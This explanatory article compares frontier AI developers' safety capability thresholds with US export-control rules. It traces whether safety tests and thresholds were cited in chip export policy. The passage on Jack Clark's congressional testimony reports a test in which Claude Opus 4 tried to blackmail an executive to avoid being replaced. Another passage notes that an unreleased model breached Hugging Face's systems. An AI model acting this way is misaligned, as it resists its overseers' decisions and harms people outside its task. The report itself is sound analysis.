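# The use of AI safety thresholds to justify export controls

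## What are capability thresholds, and how do export controls work?

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish policies that set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, defined in advance, at which the company must add safeguards. A typical threshold is the ability to help someone with a basic science education make a biological weapon. Export controls, which are much older, are laws that require a company to get a government licence before it sends certain goods, software or information abroad. The United States has used them since 2022 to limit China's access to the chips that train and run AI models, and since 2025 to restrict models as well.

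Officials and AI companies that argue for export controls now draw on the companies' safety work, some much more directly than others. Some only mention a hazard that a safety policy also names. Others cite a test result or a model's crossing of a threshold. The strongest use is to write a threshold into law, so that crossing it triggers the controls. Telling these uses apart takes some knowledge of how capability thresholds and export controls work.

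### From definition to safeguard

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities call for which safeguards. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. By the time of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had one, and nine of them set capability thresholds. Developers first wrote frameworks voluntarily, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish one and comply with it. Each developer still chooses its own thresholds.

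*Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, compares capability thresholds with two main alternatives. The first is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Compute is easy to measure but a poor proxy for danger, because better algorithms can produce a risky model with less of it, so the Forum would use it at most as a first filter. The second is risk, stated as the probability of a given harm, in the way aviation regulators cap the chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Nobody has the data to estimate that probability for AI. Capability thresholds are a compromise between the two. Export law mostly uses compute-based measures.

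Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gives the clearest account of how a threshold works in practice. One of its thresholds is for CBRN uplift, the extra help a model gives someone trying to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

1. **Definition.** Staff trace the main routes by which a model could lead to severe harm, then define the threshold as the minimal set of capabilities a model would need. A model reaches "CBRN uplift level 1" if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help, in scenarios chosen beforehand, to add expected harm on a severe scale. The comparison is with a world that has no generative AI.
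2. **Test.** Before a new frontier model's first external release, staff run "early warning evaluations". They try to give the model the tools and extra computation that a real attacker's system would have. They also set an alert threshold, designed to go off if the model might reach the real one before the next full assessment.
3. **Judgement.** When a model trips the alert, staff and outside experts assess how close it is. If they find it still far off and the risk acceptable, they may simply adjust the alert.
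4. **Safeguards.** If the model has reached the threshold, Google recommends a specified level of security for its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. It also adds protections against misuse, such as monitoring and user verification, and writes a safety case, a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal body must accept that argument before external release.

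Applying a threshold requires judgement at almost every step. Google can accept weaker security than it recommends if, for example, that security matches what other developers apply to similar models. Crossing a threshold therefore starts an assessment whose outcome depends partly on what competitors have already released.

### The thresholds side by side

The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's framework. OpenAI's is the oldest of the three and may soon be replaced. In May, OpenAI (2026) still called it "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that by August the company was rewriting it. OpenAI does not appear to have published a successor by early December.

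| Hazard | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | **Non-novel weapons:** significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain, and deploy, weapons with serious catastrophic potential. **Novel weapons:** can replace the scarce world-leading specialist whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. | **High:** gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in creating known threats. **Critical:** enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or, connected to equipment, completes the full engineering or synthesis cycle without human intervention. | **CBRN uplift level 1:** helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. A lower "tracked" level covers significant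 but not severe harm. |
| Cyberattack | No threshold in the policy's table. | **High:** removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets. **Critical:** finds and builds working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or plans and executes novel attacks from a high-level goal. | **Cyber uplift level 1:** helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale. |
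| AI research | **Automated R&D:** could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in pace, plausibly in large part because of automation, and looks set to accelerate further. | **High:** equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. **Critical:** a superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. | **Acceleration level 1:** has substantially accelerated AI progress beyond historical rates. **Automation level 1:** can fully automate any Google team working on AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. |

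The baselines in these definitions leave out current AI models. OpenAI measures help to novices against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind measures misuse against a world without generative AI. For novel weapons, Anthropic's example is a world with only the best models of 2023. A new model can therefore be over a threshold even if a rival's model already on the market gives the same help. This is sensible for a company deciding how carefully to guard its product, but a trade official can learn little from it about how much a foreign buyer would gain.

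The companies' thresholds also cover different weapons. OpenAI leaves nuclear and radiological weapons out of its thresholds and treats them as a research area in consultation with the US government, partly because the information is classified. Anthropic's current table lists only chemical and biological weapons. Google DeepMind puts chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons under one heading.

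Thresholds for AI research are the hardest to define. Anthropic illustrates "double the rate of progress" with a baseline year in which developers use 3 times the compute and algorithms become 3 times as efficient, for an effective gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, so the gain becomes 9 × 9 = 81. The company concedes that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". It is concerned about research that could threaten international security or rapidly upset "the global balance of power", which is the closest the wording of any of the three frameworks comes to foreign policy.

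Developers' requirements for models that cross a threshold vary as much as their definitions of the thresholds. Under OpenAI's framework, a model at High needs strong security, and in the biological and cyber categories it also needs safeguards against misuse before release. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic separates what it plans to do itself from its stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow if other developers do not.

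### Acting before the answer is known

Tests often do not show clearly whether a model has crossed a threshold. Developers who cannot rule it out may apply the safeguards anyway, which is called precautionary activation. The best-known case is Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025.

The threshold at issue was CBRN-3. As METR quotes it, a model reached CBRN-3 if it could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain CBRN weapons and deploy them. According to the changelog in Anthropic's policy, since October 2024 the company had also required an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from a threshold. If staff could not make that case, the stronger safeguards applied.

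The results of one trial were enough to stop Anthropic from declaring Opus 4 clear of its capability threshold for biological weapons. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring such a weapon. Some had only ordinary internet resources, while others could also use Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. The internet-only group's plans scored 25% on average and the Opus 4 group's scored 63%, about two and a half times as high. Both averages had a wide uncertainty of 13 percentage points either way, and a good plan is still a long way from a working weapon.

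Anthropic's announcement said the company had not determined whether Opus 4 had crossed the CBRN-3 threshold and needed more detailed study, but could no longer rule out the risk as it had for every earlier model. It did rule out a need for the next level of safeguards, ASL-4, on Opus 4, and a need for ASL-3 on Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released the same day. The episode is therefore not proof that an AI model reached the bioweapons threshold.

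AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) was Anthropic's name for a package of security and misuse protections. The October 2024 plan, preserved in the company's running history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026), had four layers of protection against misuse: access controls, classifiers that screen prompts and answers in real time, slower monitoring afterwards, and a rapid response to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. Anthropic also planned to make the model's weights harder to steal, for example by requiring more than one person to authorise access to them.

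OpenAI went through a similar sequence in 2026, but reached a firm conclusion. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI paused only the internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It did so partly for the same reason and partly because another of its unreleased models had breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra met the threshold. Two days later, the company released the model with stronger protections, which OpenAI's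 *Safety overview* (2026) describes. Between 7 August and 1 September, it would have been an overstatement to say that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold, because OpenAI had said only that it could not rule this out.

### The tools of export law

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of goods that have both civilian and military uses. The core of its rules, the Export Administration Regulations, is the Commerce Control List, which describes items by their technical characteristics and gives each entry a code. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090, where 3 means electronics and A means physical equipment and components. An exporter finds the code for its product, then checks whether it needs a licence for the destination. The same chip may need a licence for China but not for Canada. Most everyday goods are not on the list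 and can go to most places without a licence.

When an export needs a licence, the company applies to BIS, which consults the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. The regulations also set how strictly officials should review the application. Applications reviewed case by case have a real chance of approval, but those reviewed under a presumption of denial rarely do, so the licence requirement then works much like a ban. Licence exceptions let some shipments go ahead without an individual application.

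Other rules depend on the buyer and how the product will be used. Under the end-use rules, an exporter that knows a customer will use a product in a missile or a biological weapon needs a licence even if the product is not on the list. BIS keeps an Entity List of organisations to which exporters may not ship specified items without a licence. BIS also asserts authority over certain foreign-made products that depend on American technology or equipment, which is one reason an Nvidia chip made in Taiwan is still subject to US law.

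An export can happen inside the United States. If a company in California shows controlled technology or source code to an engineer who is a Chinese citizen, the law treats that as an export to China, called a deemed export. The rule exempts US permanent residents and people with asylum. It covers the release of technology or source code, so letting a foreign colleague use a finished product does not count unless the use reveals the technology behind it.

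BIS normally sets these controls through published rules, but it can act faster by sending a company an is-informed letter, a private notice that specified exports now need a licence. The requirement binds that company at once, with no public proposal or comment period, and outsiders may learn of it only if the company tells them. In August 2022, Nvidia disclosed such a letter covering its A100 and H100 chips, about six weeks before BIS published a general rule on advanced chips.

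### How a chip threshold works

That general rule, of October 2022, introduced the number 4,800. BIS now calls the quantity behind it total processing performance:

**total processing performance = operations per second, in trillions × bit length of each operation**

Bit length is the number of binary digits in each value the chip processes. Many AI chips run twice as fast when the numbers are half as long, so multiplying by bit length stops a chip from looking more powerful just because it handles shorter numbers. If the result differs between bit lengths, BIS uses the highest one. It also uses the speed for ordinary "dense" calculations, which is often half the figure the manufacturer advertises.

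Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

312 × 16 = 4,992

At 8 bits it performs 624 trillion, and 624 × 8 gives 4,992 again. The A100 is over the limit by 4%. The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, performs 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits:

148 × 16 = 2,368

That is less than half the limit.

The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, so Nvidia sold China the A800, a version of the A100 with a slower connection. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test, kept the 4,800 threshold, and added a measure called performance density, which is total processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. This extended the controls to smaller chips that a buyer could combine in large numbers. A chip with a total processing performance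 of at least 1,600 is now controlled if its density is 3.2 or more, and one with at least 2,400 is controlled if its density is 1.6 or more. The H20 has a total processing performance of 2,368 and an area of about 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of about 2.9. It met neither test, because its density was too low for the first and its performance was 32 points too low for the second.

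In April 2025 BIS nonetheless told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China, along with any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or connection speed, neither of which the formula measures. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch stored data, largely determines how fast the chip can run a trained model, and the H20 has more of it than the standard H100. The government began granting licences for the H20 that August.

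In December 2024 BIS also put controls on the high-bandwidth memory used in AI chips. A January 2025 rule would have extended licensing to chip exports to most of the world and to the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. In January 2026 BIS began reviewing licence applications case by case for sales to China of chips that score below 21,000 and have memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, subject to conditions. Nvidia's H200, which scores about 15,800, falls within those limits. A chip that scores 4,800 or more still needs a licence.

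### Two kinds of line

A safety threshold governs what a developer does with its own model, while an export threshold governs who may receive an item. When Anthropic activated ASL-3, it changed how it screened conversations and guarded its model weights, and it released Opus 4 the same day. When BIS placed export controls on the A100, American buyers could still use the chip for any lawful purpose without new safeguards, but Chinese buyers needed the US government's permission to get one.

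Export control thresholds and capability thresholds also rest on different evidence. Anyone with a chip's data sheet can check that 312 × 16 exceeds 4,800. Whether a model can "significantly help" a novice build a weapon depends on trials, expert opinion and a decision about how much doubt to tolerate, which the developer makes about its own product. The two kinds of threshold come closest to each other on the security of model weights. At the AI research threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers protect weights even against attackers backed by the most capable states, and Google DeepMind recommends a comparable level of security once a model can automate its research teams. An export control on weights would serve a related purpose, but it would not stop theft because it restricts only people who ask permission.

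## Where have safety thresholds and test results been cited in chip export policy?

US officials and AI companies have given many reasons since 2022 for restricting chip exports to China, but in the main documents, nobody argued that China should get fewer chips because a model had crossed a named capability threshold. Officials named some of the same hazards as the safety frameworks, but they cited intelligence and security agencies as their source. Anthropic did cite test results.

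### Four kinds of reuse

Safety work can enter a trade document in four ways, which differ in how much of a developer's judgement comes with them.

- **Naming the same hazard.** An official warns that AI could help amateurs make biological weapons. Developers worry about this too, but the official may have the idea from an intelligence agency, so the match does not prove borrowing.
- **Citing a test result.** The author reports how a particular model did on a particular test. Readers can then ask what the test measured and whether it bears on chips.
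- **Citing a crossed threshold.** The author argues from a developer's finding that a model has reached, say, OpenAI's Critical level. This takes over the developer's definition, its tests and its decision about how much doubt to accept. A precautionary activation does not qualify.
- **Making a threshold a legal trigger.** A regulator writes a level of model ability into law, and a licence requirement begins when a model reaches it.

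Where a test result appears in a document also matters, because a company may report an alarming result to ask for more government testing, then argue for chip controls a page later on quite different grounds.

### The weapons argument came first

The Bureau of Industry and Security issued its first general rule on AI chips, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), eleven months before Anthropic published the first safety framework, so the rule's weapons argument cannot have come from such a framework. The rule cited China's use of advanced computing to design and test weapons, including nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, as well as to speed up military decisions and logistics, improve autonomous military systems, and monitor its citizens.

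BIS described the danger of a state that already employs weapons designers and wants faster computers for them. One of its examples was the computing power needed to model a nuclear explosion. The developers' CBRN thresholds are mostly about people with modest training or resources. Because both dangers fall under "weapons of mass destruction", the two sets of documents can look more alike than they are.

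Export law covered these categories of weapons before AI safety frameworks did. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 directed the government to control Americans' activities related to nuclear explosives, missiles, and chemical and biological weapons. Rivalry with China has also influenced at least one safety framework. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on Chinese technology policy, in February 2025 that the company had that competition much in mind when it wrote its security levels. The ASL-3 level was meant to stop strong non-state groups from stealing models, and the two levels above it were meant to stop states from doing so.

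The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved closer to the developers' language when it updated the rule a year later. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) singled out "large dual-use AI foundation models with capabilities of concern", which it said could improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction. BIS also feared that controlled chips would train models for unmanned combat, target recognition and cyberattacks. Anthropic's framework was about a month old, but the rule's discussion of national security cites the US intelligence community's threat assessment of February 2023 and no developer's policy or test. BIS also used its own method to choose which chips to add, looking for uncontrolled chips that could train models nearly as well as the controlled ones.

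### The AI Diffusion Rule

By January 2025, officials were describing almost the same danger as the developers, who call it CBRN uplift. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, opens with the risk that AI will let non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction. BIS gave the example of a model trained on data about chemical compounds or biological sequences, which could supply protocols and help with troubleshooting so that people without expertise could design and produce weapons cheaply.

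BIS cited two government assessments from 2024 for this point. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence warned of lower barriers for non-experts, powerful offensive cyber operations and mass surveillance. The Department of Homeland Security reached a similar view on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The agencies may have learned some of this from developers' tests, but BIS does not mention any in its opening account of the risks, so the rule belongs with documents that merely name the same hazard.

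The public announcements repeated these fears, then described controls based on the number of chips. According to *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (Bureau of Industry and Security [BIS], 2025), exporters would need authorisation to send advanced chips to many more countries than before. BIS would normally approve applications until a country had used up its allocation, and refuse them after that. Applications for arms-embargoed countries, including China, would still face a presumption of denial, whatever the quantity.

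The White House gave the quantities in a fact sheet on the same day:

- Eighteen close allies and partners could buy without restriction.
- Orders of up to roughly 1,700 advanced chips needed no licence and did not count towards a country's cap.
- Buyers outside the close allies who had no special status could together purchase up to the equivalent of 50,000 advanced chips per country, or 100,000 if their government signed a security agreement with the United States.
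- A company from a country that was neither a close ally nor a country of concern could apply for trusted status and buy up to 320,000 over two years.

Companies from close allies could apply for a broader authorisation to build data centres around the world. BIS would require them to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries, and no more than 7% in any other single country. American companies would also have to keep at least half in the United States.

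None of these limits depends on what any model can do. The rule also controlled model weights once training compute passed a threshold.

The chip limits never applied in practice. BIS had given companies until 15 May 2025 to comply. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that BIS then announced it would rescind the rule, told its officials not to enforce the requirements due that day, and promised a replacement. The Commerce Department objected that the rule would burden American companies and offend dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. The new administration dropped the rule over these effects on trade and diplomacy. Its objections did not address biological weapons or cyberattack, the hazards closest to the safety frameworks, which had been the stated reason for the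 rule.

### Anthropic's early case was about the lead

Anthropic has argued for chip controls repeatedly since January 2025, but its first major argument that year, Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, did not use a capability threshold. Amodei wrote it in response to R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that came close to American models at a lower reported cost. Some commentators took R1 as proof that the controls had failed.

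Amodei replied that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything will probably arrive in 2026 or 2027 and will take millions of chips to build. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000. He argued that smugglers can hide a billion dollars' worth of chips but not a hundred billion, so well-enforced controls can still keep China from getting millions. If the controls succeed, he said, only the United States and its allies will have these models for a time, and that lead could last because AI systems can help make smarter ones. If the controls fail, he warned, China could match American AI and put more of its talent and money into military uses.

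The essay cites no safety test, biological hazard or threshold. Its argument does depend on AI's ability to do AI research, which AI research thresholds are meant to detect, but it treats that ability as the reason a lead is valuable.

Amodei gave a more safety-minded argument for chip controls in the ChinaTalk interview a few days later. He said that if the United States and China are level, neither can risk slowing down, but if the United States is two years ahead, it could use perhaps six months of that lead to make its own models safe. In his view, export controls widen the gap without forcing American companies to go faster. This argument does not require any safety threshold to have been crossed.

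In the same interview, Amodei said that DeepSeek's model had done worse than basically any other model in Anthropic's tests of whether models would produce information about biological weapons that is hard to find on Google or in textbooks. He said it had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever". He did not think current models were literally dangerous in this way, but said they might be within a year or two. He offered the result as advice to DeepSeek's engineers and did not use it to argue for withholding chips.

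Anthropic (2025) kept test results separate from export controls in its March submission to the White House on the AI Action Plan. It reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed concerning improvements in its ability to support parts of biological weapons development. It also reported that R1 answered most questions about making such weapons even when the malicious purpose was plain, though R1 itself lacked capabilities directly relevant to national security. Anthropic used both findings to support its request that the government build up its ability to test models.

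Anthropic then requested chip controls for other reasons, namely to slow adversaries' development of powerful AI and to keep a lasting American lead. It asked the administration to control the H20, require anti-smuggling agreements from high-risk countries that wanted very large data centres, consider lowering the 1,700-chip allowance, and give BIS more money for enforcement.

BIS put a licence requirement on the H20 the following month. Nvidia told investors that the government had cited the risk of the chips ending up in a Chinese supercomputer, which had also worried BIS in 2022. Anthropic's request may have contributed to the decision, but its biological tests were not part of the reason Nvidia reported.

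Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage*, published at the end of April 2025, set out the company's position on the Diffusion Rule. It estimated that by 2027 countries with older chips could face training costs ten times those of countries with the newest American chips. It also described smugglers who hid processors in prosthetic baby bumps and packed them alongside live lobsters. The published summary includes no hazard tests.

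### Test results reach Congress

On 25 June 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, cited test results to argue for chip controls before the House committee on competition with China. In *Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2025) told members that DeepSeek's models carried the same risks of misuse as American ones but lacked the protections that companies such as Anthropic apply. He then described an experiment in which researchers placed Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company and let it learn that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. In some runs, the model tried to blackmail the executive. Clark said that models from every major developer behaved similarly in such tests, and that the United States could manage the risk at home but not in China. His first recommendation "in light of this" was to maintain and strengthen controls on chip exports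 to China.

Clark attached results from tests that Anthropic also runs on its own models. The tests covered the original R1 and R1-0528, a May 2025 update.

| Test | Original R1 | R1-0528 | Claude models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up the training of another AI model (median gain) | 0.4% | 8.5% | Sonnet 3.6: 26.25%; Opus 4: 200% |
| Designing and acquiring pandemic pathogens (score out of 100) | About 17 | About 22 | Sonnet 3.7: about 50; Sonnet 4: over 80 |
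| Refusals on 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons | Not given | 4 | Two Claude 4 models: 13 and 12 |

An experienced human engineer achieved a 400% gain on the first of these tests. R1-0528 had improved more at hacking. It solved one of ten difficult security challenges about 40% of the time, while the original R1 had never solved it. On the hardest questions from one test about biological weapons, the R1 models beat Anthropic's latest model. But Clark estimated that, overall, both R1 models were about six months behind the American frontier when they came out.

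These results support only part of the case for chip controls. They suggest that DeepSeek's safeguards were weak, but also that its models were mostly much less able than Claude to help with the dangerous work. The case also depends on the claims that Chinese models will catch up and that fewer chips would delay this. In his written section on export controls, Clark argues about compute, smuggling and manufacturing, and does not mention the tests again. The section on DeepSeek ends by recommending that the government design its own national security tests.

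Clark suggested a new threshold, under which Anthropic would consider a model's capabilities worthy of national security attention if it outscored the best American models on these tests. This threshold is relative to what American companies have already built, so it suits the concerns of trade policy better than the developers' existing thresholds do, but it is not in Anthropic's safety framework.

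Other arguments at the hearing relied more on smuggling. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Congress Urged to Pass Two Bills to Tighten Chip Export Controls* (2025), Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network asked Congress to pass the Chip Security Act, which would require controlled chips to contain a way of verifying their location. Beall also supported the Remote Access Security Act, aimed at Chinese firms that use American chips through cloud providers. Beall argued that reports of large-scale smuggling showed glaring gaps in existing controls.

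Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, a response to the White House plan of July 2025, called strict export controls a crucial next step. Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company in the Senate that December, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap.

### The 2028 paper

Anthropic's *2028*, published on 14 May 2026, cites more safety evidence than any of the company's earlier arguments for chip controls. It describes two futures. In one, the United States tightens chip controls and stops Chinese developers from copying American models, and by 2028 it leads China by 12 to 24 months. In the other, it does not, and China is nearly level. Anthropic prefers the first future mainly because it fears that the Chinese Communist Party would use powerful AI for repression at home and military advantage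 abroad. The paper also uses safety evidence to support its case at four points.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is in the same department as BIS, compared DeepSeek's R1-0528 with American models. Anthropic reports that when testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The comparison comes from a government body rather than a competitor, but it does not measure how much the answers would have helped an attacker.

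The gap also depends on the test. In the results Clark gave Congress, R1-0528 failed to refuse 20 of 24 questions about biological weapons (83%), while the two Claude 4 models failed to refuse 46% and 50%. CAISI used different questions and methods, so neither set of results can be used to correct the other. But "94% against 8%" is not a general measure of how much safer American models are. Anthropic also points out that Chinese developers often release their models' weights, which lets users remove the safeguards. A better refusal rate would give limited protection for such a model.

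Anthropic says that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025, and that none had disclosed tests for CBRN risks. It treats this as a sign of weaker safety practice, but some of the developers may have run tests without publishing them. Anthropic also cites an independent assessment which found that Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, failed to refuse CBRN-related requests far more often than leading American models.

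**Cyberattack.** In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find software flaws and chain them into attacks on its own. With its help, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Anthropic asks readers to imagine that a Chinese developer had built such a model first and that the Chinese state had used it to break into American infrastructure. Of the four points, this one depends most directly on what a model can do rather than how it is guarded. But Anthropic's table of capability thresholds has no entry for cyberattack, so the company could not cite a threshold that the model had crossed.

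**AI research.** Developers with more chips can run more experiments and so find better algorithms. Anthropic argues that as models take over more of this research, "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage", and a lead in chips becomes a lasting lead in AI. Amodei had made the same point more tentatively in January 2025. The paper presents this as an argument about where AI research is heading and does not claim that any model has met the company's AI research threshold.

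Anthropic then recommends more enforcement against smuggling, and rules to stop Chinese companies from using controlled chips in foreign data centres. It also wants tighter controls on chipmaking equipment and action against distillation, which here means covertly collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a rival model. Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers that these measures would slow, so its interest in them is commercial as well as about safety. That is a good reason to give CAISI's figures more weight than Anthropic's tests of its rivals.

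### No threshold cited by name

The table sorts the documents by how they draw on safety work.

| Date | Document | Main reason for chip controls | Kind of reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Bureau of Industry and Security, first chip rule | China's weapons design, military and surveillance | None possible: older than any safety framework |
| October 2023 | Bureau of Industry and Security, updated rule | Advanced models could improve weapons and warfare | Same hazard |
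| January 2025 | Bureau of Industry and Security, AI Diffusion Rule | Weapons made by non-experts, cyberattack, rights abuses | Same hazard |
| January 2025 | Amodei, essay | Military balance and a lasting lead | None; treats AI research ability as an advantage |
| March 2025 | Anthropic, White House submission | Slowing adversaries, keeping the lead | Test results, but in support of government testing |
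| April 2025 | Anthropic, position on the Diffusion Rule | Compute lead and smuggling | None |
| June 2025 | Clark, House testimony | Spread of powerful AI without safeguards | Test results |
| May 2026 | Anthropic, 2028 paper | Keeping democracies ahead of the Chinese state | Same hazard and test results |

None of these documents cites ASL-3, OpenAI's High level or any other named capability threshold as a reason to restrict chips. For the BIS rules, this finding covers the officials' account of the risks, where such a citation would most likely appear, but not every later provision. It also does not cover the text of bills in Congress.

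Two passages come close to using a safety threshold to justify export controls. Amodei named the ASL levels in the ChinaTalk interview, but he was discussing how to prevent model theft, not which chips to sell. Clark told Congress that R1-0528 fell well below an expected "50% refusal threshold" on dangerous biological questions, but that is a standard for how often a model should decline, not a capability threshold.

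Timing explains part of the absence, since Anthropic first activated ASL-3 in May 2025, after BIS had written all three rules. But Clark also left ASL-3 out a month later, as did Anthropic in 2026. A likelier reason is that a developer's threshold describes its own model. Someone arguing about chip exports to China needs evidence about what Chinese developers have built or will build, and tests of DeepSeek's models provide that more directly than a decision about Claude.

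### Sales to China went ahead

US chip export controls loosened after Anthropic activated ASL-3, which suggests that crossed thresholds were not driving chip policy. In July 2025 the administration reversed the block it had placed on the H20 three months earlier. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's total processing performance, to approved customers in China. The US government would receive 25% of the proceeds. BIS followed in January 2026 with its policy of case-by-case review.

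BIS's conditions for these sales mostly protect American supply and restrict who may use the chips. For example, shipments to China may not exceed half the volume sold to American customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test the chips before export, but it tests their performance, not that of any AI model.

The administration has not abandoned controls. Trump has said that the most advanced chips, including Nvidia's Blackwell generation, should not go to China, and the AI Action Plan called for denying advanced computing power to foreign adversaries. Critics in Washington consider the remaining limits too weak. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that China lawfully buys large volumes of advanced AI chips and uses cloud services to get around the controls. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* in June, Feith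 (2026), a former National Security Council official, defended export controls as a way to preserve American technological, economic and security advantages.

Supporters of chip sales to China mostly argue about market share and technological dependence. ChinaTalk's interviewer told Amodei that, in Nvidia's view, every chip the company cannot sell in China creates demand for Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from about 95% to 50%. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, defended the return of H20 sales that July, arguing that the United States should sell China enough chips to keep its developers dependent on American technology while holding back the best ones.

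Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggested that the controls may be speeding up China's progress, because its engineers are learning to do more with less computing power. It added that overly broad controls cost American companies sales while doing little for the US lead in AI. In the 2028 paper, Anthropic counters that finding more efficient methods itself requires many chips, because it takes many experiments. The paper also cites an estimate that Huawei would produce only 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027.

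All of these arguments for sales are compatible with DeepSeek's safeguards being weak. A supporter of sales could accept all of CAISI's results and still think that withholding the H200 would strengthen Huawei more than it slowed DeepSeek. Amodei conceded to ChinaTalk that China will probably catch up in chips over 10 to 15 years, but he expects the contest over powerful AI to come by 2030 at the latest and wants export policy to focus on the years before then.

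## How did one training-compute number pass from safety reporting into export law?

American officials came closest to making a safety threshold a legal trigger when they adopted a number that measures the computation used to train a model, not what the model can do. In October 2023 President Biden used a threshold of 10^26 operations to decide which developers had to give the government safety information. Less than fifteen months later BIS used the same figure to decide which models needed an export licence. California and China have since used it for their own purposes.

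### The 2023 executive order

Biden's Executive Order 14110 began by defining a "dual-use foundation model" in terms of danger. The term covered large, broadly trained models that were very good at tasks posing a serious risk to security, or that someone could easily modify to be so. Examples included models that substantially lowered the barrier for non-experts to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and models that enabled powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws. The developers' safety frameworks describe similar hazards.

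Nobody can apply such a definition to a model that does not exist yet, so until the Commerce Department devised a better test, the order applied its reporting duty to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Officials evidently did not think that a given amount of compute posed the same danger in every field.

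A developer above the compute threshold had to tell the government about its training plans, how it protected the model's weights, and the model's safety test results. It did not need permission to train, release or export the model.

The order also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer who rented enough computing power for a 10^26-operation training run. Work on both sets of rules went to BIS, which already ran export controls. In September 2024 BIS proposed that companies report every quarter if they planned a training run above 10^26 operations in the next six months. It had not finalised that rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025.

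### Entry 4E091

By then BIS had written the number into export law. Alongside its limits on chips, the AI Diffusion Rule added what the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) called "a new control on artificial intelligence (AI) model weights". The Commerce Control List entry, 4E091, fell under computer technology and covered the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, unless the developer had published them.

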